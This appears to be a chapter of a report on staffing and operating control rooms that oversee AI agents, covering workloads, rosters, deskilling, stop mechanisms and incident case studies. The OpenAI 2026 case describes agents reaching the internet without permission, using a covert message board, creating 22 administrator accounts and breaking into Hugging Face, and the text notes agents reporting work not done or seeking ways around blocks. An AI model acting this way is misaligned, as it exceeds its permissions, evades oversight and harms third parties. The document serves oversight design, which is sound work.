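Requests for help that arrive in bunches can overload staff even if the daily total stays the same. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study a system in which a car that expects difficulty sends its current state to a remote centre and asks for help. Software then simulates a batch of possible futures, and several people advise on them at the same time. Larger batches cover more possibilities but occupy more staff at once. Daw and colleagues model the workload as a quantity that jumps with each batch and then gradually falls, and calculate how often it will exceed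 what the staff can handle. They still find remote centres much more efficient than keeping a safety driver in each car.

If the 4,083 alerts came in batches of ten, an average of 17 supervisors would still be needed, but the number needed at any moment would vary more than twice as much. Keeping the same safety margin, measured in standard deviations, would take about 36 seats instead of 25. Grouping related alerts reduces the work. The 300 attempts to restart a payment database, described earlier, would occupy 25 supervisors for 72 minutes if each were reviewed separately, but might occupy one supervisor for six minutes if they were grouped into a single entry.

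A company can also reduce the rate at which alerts arrive. The robotaxi company Zoox says in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars, add staff or transfer requests to another centre. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora driverless truck will pull over safely if nobody answers.

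Operators of AI agents could do the same. When more than 20 alerts are waiting, for example, the system could hold back new maintenance jobs and let agents continue only with work that rarely raises alerts. This protects the supervisors' time even if nobody notices that the queue is growing. It works only for tasks that can stop safely, so the company has to identify those tasks beforehand.

### Minimum crews

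Queueing calculations can understate staffing needs when alerts are rare. A room that gets one alert an hour, which takes six minutes to handle, has a load of 0.1, so one supervisor would be idle 90% of the time. But that supervisor may be on a break when the alert arrives, or may need to pause the agents and restore payments by hand at the same time.

American nuclear plants are staffed to a minimum crew size instead. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) has long required a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, even when little is happening. While the reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls.

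The rule's table of crew sizes didn't cover plants that run many small reactors from one control room, as the American company NuScale's design does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a smaller crew of three licensed operators for up to 12 reactors after NuScale tested crews of that size in a simulator. The commission began a broad revision of its reactor rules in 2025, so anyone who needs the exact requirements should check the current text.

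The approval of NuScale's crew applied to reactors with safety features that demand little of the operators, and it rested on tests with that crew in that control room, so it shouldn't encourage a software company to give each person four systems. The company can reuse the method better than the number, by listing what has to happen in the first minutes of its worst plausible emergency and working out which of those jobs one person can't do together. In the invented operation, one supervisor might stop the agents while another restores payments and a third keeps answering unrelated alerts. The operation would then need three supervisors, even on a night when the queueing formula gives one. The company should then rehearse the emergency with three people to find out whether it has left anything out.

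For each hour, the company schedules the minimum crew or the number from the queueing calculation, whichever is larger. A minimum crew will often have little to do, so it faces the problems of watching when nothing happens. Other work can help fill the time, as long as people can drop it at once.

### From seats to staff

A seat that must be filled at all hours needs 8,760 hours of work a year. Someone who works 40 hours a week and misses eight weeks a year for holidays, illness and training provides 1,760 hours. Each seat therefore needs about five people, and 25 seats need about 125.

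Breaks can raise that number. Remote staff at the self-driving company May Mobility work for six hours and 55 minutes of a shift lasting seven hours and 45 minutes, according to the company's reply to Markey. If the invented company gave the same breaks and counted them as working time, it would need about 140 people to keep 25 seats filled. Multiplying the number of seats by three, for three eight-hour shifts, doesn't account for weekends or holidays.

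### What supervision costs

At the $100 an hour used earlier for a supervisor, 25 seats cost about $21.9 million a year, or nearly $15 per alert. Only 83 of the day's alerts are real, so the company pays about $720 for each real alert that reaches a person. If supervisors recognise 70% of them, each harmful action they stop costs about $1,030. If they recognise only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the cost rises to about $5,300.

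Changes to the checker affect the number of supervisors needed more than anything the supervisors do. The next table is based on six minutes per alert and enough seats that no more than about 6% of alerts wait and no supervisor is busy more than 70% of the time.

| What reaches the control room | Alerts a day | Seats | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the checker's first stage flags | About 85,000 | About 500 | About 2,500 |
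| Everything both stages flag | 4,083 | 25 | 125 |
| The same, but read-only actions skip the checker | About 1,680 | 12 | 60 |
| Only flagged actions that nobody could undo in time | About 204 | 3 | 15 |

In the first row, 390 seats would be enough to limit the share of alerts that have to wait to about 5%, because large teams cope better than small ones when alerts happen to arrive close together. But the people in those seats would be busy 91% of the time. The row also shows the value of the checker's second stage, which is surely cheaper to run than employing more than 2,000 additional supervisors.

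The last row needs three seats, although one person could cope with the alarm rate. At six minutes per alert, a lone supervisor would be busy 85% of the time and the average alert would wait 34 minutes. The 3,879 alerts that no longer reach the control room still need some attention. If staff spend 30 seconds reading each one the next day, that adds about 32 hours of work a day, but nobody has to do it at night or within ten minutes.

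Cutting the supervisors' handling time from six minutes to three would reduce the seats from 25 to about 15 and save nearly $8.8 million a year. If it also lowered the detection rate from 70% to 60%, about eight more harmful actions would get through each day, or 3,000 a year, and the company would come out ahead only if the average one cost less than about $2,900. The company could check whether detection falls by running seeded tests during a trial of the faster pace.

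Few figures on the cost of oversight have been published. In *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey estimates, as mentioned earlier, that human oversight of a bank's customer-service agent costs about three times as much as the AI model. On its figures, halving the price of the model would save at most an eighth of the agent's variable running cost, while halving the oversight would save more than a third. McKinsey therefore advises companies to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify reviews. It doesn't explain how it arrived at its figures, which leave out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

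### Why ratios don't transfer

People often describe staffing as a ratio. Banking Dive, for example, reports a McKinsey forecast that one bank employee will supervise 20 to 30 AI agents. Such ratios vary enormously, even among vehicles:

| Setting | What the person does | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Remote truck driving, simulated | Drives one truck at a time, and changes trucks between trips | 1.7 |
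| Waymo's fleet | Answers questions that take seconds | 43 |
| Goodall's estimate for all American driving | Helps for five minutes after every 397 hours of driving | About 600 |

The first row comes from *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), in which 0.6 remote drivers per truck were enough to complete every trip with almost no queue. In that simulation, a remote driver can switch to another truck only when the first has stopped. The figure of 43 counts Waymo's whole fleet, including parked or charging cars, so it overstates the number of moving cars per person.

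A ratio can also go out of date within the same company. Motional's reply to Markey says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, because its cars had learned to get around them. When software handles the common problems, each vehicle needs help less often, but the remaining requests may take longer to resolve. If they do, cutting staff in proportion to the number of requests would leave too few people.

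A planner can check a ratio of agents to supervisors by converting it into minutes of work. In the invented operation with 100 agents, each agent raises about 1.7 alerts an hour, and each alert takes six minutes. A supervisor with 25 of those agents, the middle of the bank forecast, would receive about 255 minutes of work every hour.

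## Selecting, training and rostering the supervisors

A control room needs people to read alerts, stop a whole group of agents if necessary, repair the payment servers and decide what the checker flags. A company with few staff will want to give one person several of these jobs. Some combinations are harmless, but others give that person a reason to ignore a problem.

| Role | What this person does | What this person should not do |
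|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer | Decides on alerts and can pause any single agent | Change the checker's rules, or approve an action they asked for |
| Shift lead | Can stop every agent of one kind without asking anybody | Take a full share of alerts, which leaves no time to notice a pattern |
| Engineer for the affected system | Knows how the system behaves and repairs it | Decide alone that the agents that broke it may start again |
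| Owner of the checker | Sets its rules, tests it, and tells the control room when it stops | Report to the team whose agents it checks |

The reporting line matters most for the checker's owner. Suppose one rule raises 300 false alarms a week and stops one harmful refund a month. The team that runs the refund agents deals with all 300 delays, while another department's budget covers the harmful refund. If the refund team's manager sets the owner's bonus, the rule probably won't last. The owner could report to the head of risk instead. But nobody blames a risk department for slow refunds, so the owner's targets should include the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate.

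Software should enforce these separations where it can. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, each remote assistant's account opens only the tools that person is certified to use, and the assistants can't access the systems that enforce this limit. On a quiet night, one person might act as both reviewer and shift lead. Keeping the checker's owner independent requires no extra staff, so even a small company can do it.

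### A central room or the agents' own team

The supervisors can sit together in a central control room, or each team can supervise the agents it runs. All seven self-driving companies that answered Markey use central rooms, but their supervisors handle similar problems across cities, such as blocked lanes in Phoenix and Austin. A company with several kinds of agent can learn little from their choice, because a payment fault looks nothing like a network fault.

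A central room is cheaper to staff than a seat in each team. Filling one seat around the clock takes about five people, so ten teams with a seat each would need 50, while a shared minimum crew of three needs 15. Central reviewers also see more alerts, and they have no project that suffers when they stop an agent.

The case for the team is that its engineers know things the central reviewers don't. They may know that last week's update left a server unreliable. They also have to deal with the results of their agents' mistakes, and they still work on the system, which keeps their skills fresh.

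In most companies, reviewers in the central room should look at actions first and have the power to stop agents, and each team should have an engineer on call for anything the reviewers can't judge. This fails if an action can wait only ten minutes and the engineer takes 40 to answer. Reviewers therefore need enough training to make a safe decision alone, which will usually be to refuse the action.

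### What supervisors need to know

Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether a result is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. Each would miss some problems on live systems. An oversight expert who understood language models but not payments might not see why disabling the sixth payment server matters. An experienced engineer might see a normal shutdown command and not ask whether the agent had finished its safety checks, because a human colleague would have finished them first.

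If the company can hire only one kind of supervisor, it should probably hire the engineer. Agents have fairly few common failures, which include reporting work that didn't happen, reading too much into a request and looking for a way around a block. A trainer can teach these from incident records in a few weeks, but learning how a payment system behaves under load takes much longer. This recommendation is a judgement based on training time, and no study has compared how well the two kinds of supervisor handle agents' alerts.

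Self-driving companies use different criteria to hire supervisors. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. Interiano writes that Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom work, a closed course and work supervised by an instructor.

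### Licences and recent practice

Operators in older industries must prove their competence before they start work and keep proving it afterwards. The table gives the main American requirements as they stood in 2025, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began revising its rules.

| Job | Before starting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Medical and written examinations, and an operating test at the plant and in a simulator | An operating test every year, a written examination every two years, and a new licence after six |
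| Control tower operator | Written and practical tests, and experience working in a tower | Work at that tower in three of the past six months, or a fresh demonstration of competence |
| Grid operator | A written examination | Continuing education, some of it in simulations, to renew a three-year certificate |

A reactor operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before working alone again. Under a similar rule for agent supervisors, a manager who last supervised agents two years ago would not qualify to cover a Christmas shift.

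It is hard to measure how much each requirement contributes to safety, because nobody will run a reactor with an unlicensed crew for comparison. The requirement for recent practice is the easiest to copy. A company could certify each supervisor for particular kinds of alert and let each certification lapse if the supervisor goes, say, three months without handling that kind.

Waymo's assistants already do something similar, passing a separate test for each type of request and recertifying every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visiting one site for several days. It confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to best practice, but following the guide doesn't show how often the assistants give the right answer.

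Waymo also suspends an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake, until they complete remedial training. This protects the next passenger, but it could discourage assistants from reporting a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety problems. A control room can combine both policies by requiring retraining after a serious error but never punishing anyone for reporting it.

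### Hours, breaks and nights

Limits on working hours address both exhaustion over days and loss of attention over minutes. To prevent exhaustion, American nuclear rules as of 2025 cap work at 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and generally require ten hours off between shifts. Somebody could work six 12-hour shifts in a row within those caps, though further rules on days off bring the average down. Britain's scheme for air traffic controllers also covers attention, by requiring a 30-minute break after at most two hours at the controls.

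The clock experiments described earlier support such breaks, since half an hour's rest fully restored detection. Factory injury records support them too. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald found in *Rest breaks and accident risk* (2003) that the risk of injury at a car plant roughly doubled between the first half hour after a break and the last half hour before the next one. In *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), Folkard and Tucker pooled studies of shift workers and found that the risk of accidents and injuries was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The risk also rose over successive nights and was 36% higher on the fourth than on the first. These percentages don't transfer to missed alerts, but the pattern is a reason to schedule two or three nights in a row instead of five.

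The self-driving companies' rosters vary a good deal:

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Just under seven hours of work, daytime only | Ten minutes for every 75 worked, plus half an hour for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of work | Two of 15 minutes, plus half an hour for lunch |
| Waymo | Nine hours, including 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Staff can log out whenever they feel tired |
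| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, on three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, always away from the desk |

Aurora's staff average an ordinary 42 hours a week, but the last hours of a 12-hour night shift are a poor time to judge an unfamiliar alert. Waymo's software reassigns requests as soon as someone logs out, so a tired assistant can stop without leaving a car waiting. This is worth copying if the shift lead can see how many people are still logged in.

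In the invented operation, supervisors could reasonably work on alerts for 90 minutes and then do something else for 30, which would let four people cover three seats. They could spend the half hour practising server restarts or updating the written procedures. Reading the previous day's low-priority alerts would be too similar to the work they need a break from. Even practice may restore attention less than rest does, so some of the half hours should be proper breaks.

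The company can also give the night shift fewer decisions, for example by leaving work that can't be undone until morning, when more engineers are awake. But companies schedule maintenance at night because fewer customers are using the service. Moving the overnight payment server update that the engineer asked for to noon would put more payments at risk if it went wrong.

Rosters don't help someone who slept badly and won't admit it. May Mobility's staff answer questions about rest and sobriety before each shift, and a manager also assesses them. Those who become too tired during a shift leave active duty without being disciplined. Tesla also lets staff stop when they report fatigue, but says that working while drowsy may lead to dismissal. Someone who has already worked drowsy for an hour therefore has less reason to report it under Tesla's rule.

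A quiet room can make sleepiness worse. Aurora limits irrelevant conversation and personal devices at its assistants' desks. These limits make sense where requests arrive constantly, but on a night with one alert an hour, conversation may keep people awake. Banning phones and allowing conversation would suit most control rooms better.

### Handing over

On the day of the 2003 blackout, an analyst at the Midwest's grid coordinator turned off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the condition of the grid. The analyst fixed a fault in the program, then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. Staff discovered this at about 2:40 p.m., more than an hour and a half later. Temporary changes like this are easy to lose track of when one person takes over from another.

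The outgoing supervisor should therefore hand over a written list of everything that isn't in its normal state:

- agents on pause, and who may restart them;
- alerts that somebody has silenced, and when the silence ends;
- faults in the checker or its connections;
- actions waiting for approval, with their deadlines;
- anything that seemed odd but didn't justify an alert.

Software can fill in most of the list, but a person has to supply the last item. The incoming supervisor should read the list, ask questions and then formally take over, so that it is always clear who is responsible. Waymo's example shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. and 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., overlap by an hour, though the company doesn't say whether it uses the hour for handovers. A 15-minute handover at each of three shift changes a day would add about 3% to paid hours.

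### Whether supervisors lose their skills

A supervisor who relies on a checker every day may become worse at finding harm without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, where doctors began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

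Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

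The study was observational, and something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The two patient groups differed in sex and use of sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Osmani also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

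The study's detection rate with AI adds to the doubt. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months before. By contrast, Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Either the doctors in the study had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed, or both.

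In The Hospitalist, the researchers defend their result by saying that detection rates fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, and fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. Regression to the mean could explain those larger falls, since a centre with an unusually good quarter tends to have a more ordinary one next. With only about 34 unaided examinations per doctor after the AI arrived, the results for individual doctors are weak evidence.

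A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference well within chance. The confidence interval still allows a fall to about 23%, a loss of about five percentage points, which is slightly smaller than the Polish one.

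The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still had it for some of their patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI has gone. That would be little help to control room supervisors, who use the checker every day and lose it without warning, so their position would be closer to that of the Polish doctors.

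The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients while they had the AI, up from 31.9%. Once they no longer had it, their results were not significantly better than before they had used it. A company therefore shouldn't expect supervisors to learn what harm looks like just by watching what the checker flags.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are, and recommends measuring performance with and without AI. A control room can do this every quarter by having supervisors judge recorded actions without seeing the checker's verdicts. If each of 125 supervisors judges three harmful cases hidden among harmless ones, the 375 results would give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of harmful cases judged correctly since the previous quarter.

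### Manual practice and simulators

The simplest way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. Suppose the agents restart 1,000 servers a day and the company assigns 20 of those restarts to people. Each of the 125 supervisors would then do about five a month. At ten minutes each, the restarts would take a little over three hours of staff time a day. The supervisors would learn what a normal restart looks like, including how long it takes and which warnings they can ignore.

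Supervisors need a simulator to train for a night when agents have disabled five payment servers, because routine restarts won't prepare them for it. For a software company, the simulator can be a copy of the control room's screens that replays recorded events. Waymo trains its assistants on real recordings. May Mobility searches its database for sessions that an assistant could have handled better and turns them into simulations. Its trainees first pass a simulator test, then work with real vehicles on private roads, and finally work under supervision on public roads.

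The exercises should include a checker that has failed or gives wrong advice, because supervisors need their own judgement most then. They should also include some harmless events that look alarming, because if every exercise ends in disaster, supervisors learn that stopping everything is always right. None of the self-driving companies reports before-and-after results for its simulator training, so a company should compare trained and untrained supervisors on the same cases before it spends heavily on realism.

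### Threat image projection

Airports test baggage screeners during normal work by adding pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Screeners rarely meet a real bomb, so the added pictures give them something to find and feedback on their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports whose detection rate falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

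Detection rates for projected threats may overstate how well screeners find realistic ones, because some projected threats are obviously false. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats, and that earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, and 34% of those images seemed to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught every threat in such images, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones.

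The problem was much worse when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, where 65% of images had a flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, than when it appeared in a bag, where 8% did. A company that tests its supervisors with false alerts can expect a similar problem. An invented session with four steps and a wrong refund will look suspicious whatever the details of the refund. Copying a long real session and changing one step would be better. The company could also mix old test alerts with real ones and ask supervisors to pick out the tests. If they can, the test results overstate how well they perform.

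Riz à Porta and colleagues didn't measure whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. It might, because people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare, and feedback can improve motivation. In the laboratory, feedback made people miss rare targets more often, but that feedback followed every picture and mostly confirmed that there was no target. Feedback about a projected threat tells screeners whether they missed something. Airports have used projection for years, but there is better evidence for its value as a test than for its value as training.

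The test is useful only if someone uses its results. The US Congress's audit office, GAO (2016), found that airports weren't sending complete projection results to the Transportation Security Administration's national database, partly because of incompatible software. The gaps limited the agency's use of the data to improve training. The agency has since acted on GAO's recommendation to fix this.

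A control room also runs far fewer tests than an airport. Five a day, shared among 125 supervisors, comes to about 15 per person a year. A supervisor who catches 80% of harmful alerts on average would, by chance, catch ten or fewer of those 15 about one year in six. The live tests can measure the room as a whole, but decisions about one person's certificate should be based on a larger set of cases in the simulator.

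## Responding to an alert

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it before the damage occurs. The checker has to detect the action, the alert has to reach a supervisor, the supervisor has to understand it, and the response has to take effect. If the action does its harm after a time *H*, the company has a time budget:

detection + notification + understanding + action < *H*

### The time budget

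If the checker only reported actions instead of holding them, and agent 31 took the sixth payment server out of service, all payments would stop within five seconds. In a slower case, an agent wrongly marks a set of backups as unneeded, and the storage system deletes them after 72 hours.

| Stage | Last payment server | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 second | Up to 24 hours, by a daily comparison of records |
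| Notification | 2 seconds | Up to 12 hours, until someone reads the report |
| Understanding | 30 seconds | 4 hours |
| Action | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| **Total** | **38 seconds** | **About 40 hours** |
| **Time until harm** | **5 seconds** | **72 hours** |

In the first case, payments stop 33 seconds before anyone can respond. Restoring a server takes another four minutes, so at 40 payments a minute the company loses about 182 payments. A supervisor who understood the alert instantly would save only 20 of them. Blocking the action beforehand would save them all, either by having the checker hold it or by setting a hard limit that keeps at least one payment server running. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that preventing such incidents would require safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

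The backups leave 32 hours to spare, and a faster supervisor would add almost nothing to that margin. But if nobody reads the report at weekends, notification can take two days longer, which raises the total to 88 hours, and by then the backups are gone. The company could pay someone to read the report on Saturdays and Sundays, or have the storage system wait a week before deleting anything.

Staffing matters most for harm that takes between a few minutes and an hour. The response-time budget should allow for the wait in the busiest hour. When alerts in the invented operation doubled for an hour, a new alert waited about 22 minutes, which is longer than the whole budget for an action that does its harm in 20 minutes.

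### Ways to stop an agent

Supervisors need several ways to stop an agent, because each leaves something running or breaks something else.

| Method | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new actions but keeps its session | Commands it has already sent keep running |
| Withdraw credentials | Live systems refuse the agent's passwords and keys | The agent may have others, and agents that share them stop too |
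| Isolate the system | Nothing can reach the affected system | Customers may lose the service as well |
| End the session | The agent shuts down for good | Its working memory, which may show what it planned next, is lost |
| Roll back | Restores earlier settings or data | Someone else's good changes disappear, or a faulty version returns |

In most cases, supervisors should work down the table. A pause comes first because it is easy to undo. If the live systems' logs still show the agent acting ten seconds later, the supervisor withdraws its credentials. This may not be enough if the agent has created new credentials. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created.

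Isolation is for harm that continues without the agent, such as damage from a script it left running. Ending the session can wait until someone has saved the records. Rolling back comes last because someone first has to find out what the agent changed, and an agent that is still running may repeat the change.

If the damage grows every second, the supervisor should go straight to whichever method stops it fastest, even if that interrupts the service. The shift lead needs to know in advance which method that is for each system.

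A stop command should also work without the cooperation of the software it is meant to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for its research work. Each job has an identity number, and the servers that run the models check that the job still has permission before they produce any output for it. A stop command cuts the job off from model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI put the check in those servers because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the company continually checks for models running outside the system.

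The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the time budget. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the count starts when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job, and that the job's other software may keep running afterwards. If 100 agents shared the invented operation's work equally, they would take about 405 actions in 35 seconds, or about four each. That delay is acceptable for an agent issuing wrong refunds one at a time, but not for one about to switch off the last payment server.

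### Safe states and half-finished work

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do harm. If a supervisor ends agent 31's session and does nothing else, five payment servers stay out of service. If an agent stops after sending a refund but before marking the order as refunded, the next agent may send the money again.

For each kind of work, the company therefore has to define a safe state in which the stopped system does no further harm.

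| Work | Dangerous place to stop | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Money sent, order not updated | Every refund either complete in both records or cancelled |
| Server updates | Several servers out of service | Enough tested servers running to handle all payments |
| Network changes | Half the equipment on the new setting | All of it on the last setting known to work |
| Security responses | Intruder locked out of one account but not another | All suspect accounts locked |

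Engineers can make some work safe to interrupt at any moment. A database transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect, which would solve the refund problem if both records were in one database. A server update takes too long for that, but engineers can divide it into steps that each end in a safe state. An agent that returned each server to service before starting the next would never have more than one server out of action. The supervisor's screen could then have two buttons, one to stop after the current step and one to stop immediately.

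The company also has to decide what agents do when the system that authorises them fails. Control Room denies every request until the system is working again, which is called failing closed. This suits research, where a stalled job mainly delays the researchers. On a live system, it could stop an agent that has locked an intruder out of one account but not yet the second. The invented company could stop refunds when the checker fails, but let agents keep restarting crashed servers and locking suspect accounts within hard limits.

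### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, a program with no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened when a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers.

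From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight emailed a group of staff about an error in the router, sending 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Staff had 89 minutes to fix the fault before it could cause any losses, but nobody acted.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending new orders to fill customer orders that were already complete. Senior staff saw a large number of shares building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

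Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. Before stopping the system, the team rolled back the new software on the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to make the same mistake as the eighth. The orders continued for about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million.

Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. Only an automatic stop could have acted that fast, but a person with a clear instruction could still have prevented most of the loss. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router five minutes after the market opened would have limited the total to roughly $50 million.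 The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI staff read the first alert from the monitoring tool and investigated it. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows who knew what before the company linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date | What people learned | What they decided |
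|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed, and another alert followed | Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
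| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw they had found | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't detect it | – |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
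| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and compared findings with Hugging Face | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved and blocked the test entirely |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Detection and notification had worked, but the responders didn't understand how serious the activity was. The decision to let the test continue is easier to understand because the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, so suspicious activity could look like the agents doing their job.

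The observation in May might have changed that judgement if the on-call staff had known about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts it among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The report doesn't say whether the on-call staff in June knew what the other team had seen.

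Outside critics focus on what happened after the failure of 4 July. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that OpenAI knew by then that agents were exploiting the service and was negligent not to add monitoring. Repairing the first flaw wasn't enough, because the agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Closer monitoring might have revealed the second escape, but stopping the test on 27 June wouldn't have repaired either flaw.

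Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. Agents continued to gain access to OpenAI's own systems during that time.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a new rule for responding to alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the activity probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

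Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to pause a test. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

The rule still depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders on 27 June had traced the activity to a known test, and someone in their position might call the alert false for that reason. A company that copies the rule should say that an alert is false only if the agent had permission to do what it did. Knowing which agent did it, or why, isn't enough to call the alert false.

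Business Today reports that OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on a recording of the July activity. In this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the team had taken another 30 minutes to decide what to do, it would still have had plenty of time to stop the agents. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and the test measured only how soon an alert would arrive, not what the people who received it would do.

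The rule was tested in practice on 20 September, in the case mentioned earlier of a model that reached the internet during training. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05, but that staff didn't stop the run until 12:34, by hand.

Under the rule, the teams should have paused the run by about 10:35 if they couldn't show that the alert was false. They paused it two hours later. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, which caused confusion about whether the run needed to stop, according to OpenAI's account. The staff may have taken the failure as a sign that no action was needed.

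Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when OpenAI searched for similar cases, it also found that some reviewers had assumed an agent's attempt to get outside had failed if the agent didn't obtain the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services. The monitoring system had rated some cases as less severe than they were. OpenAI has since revised its response procedures.

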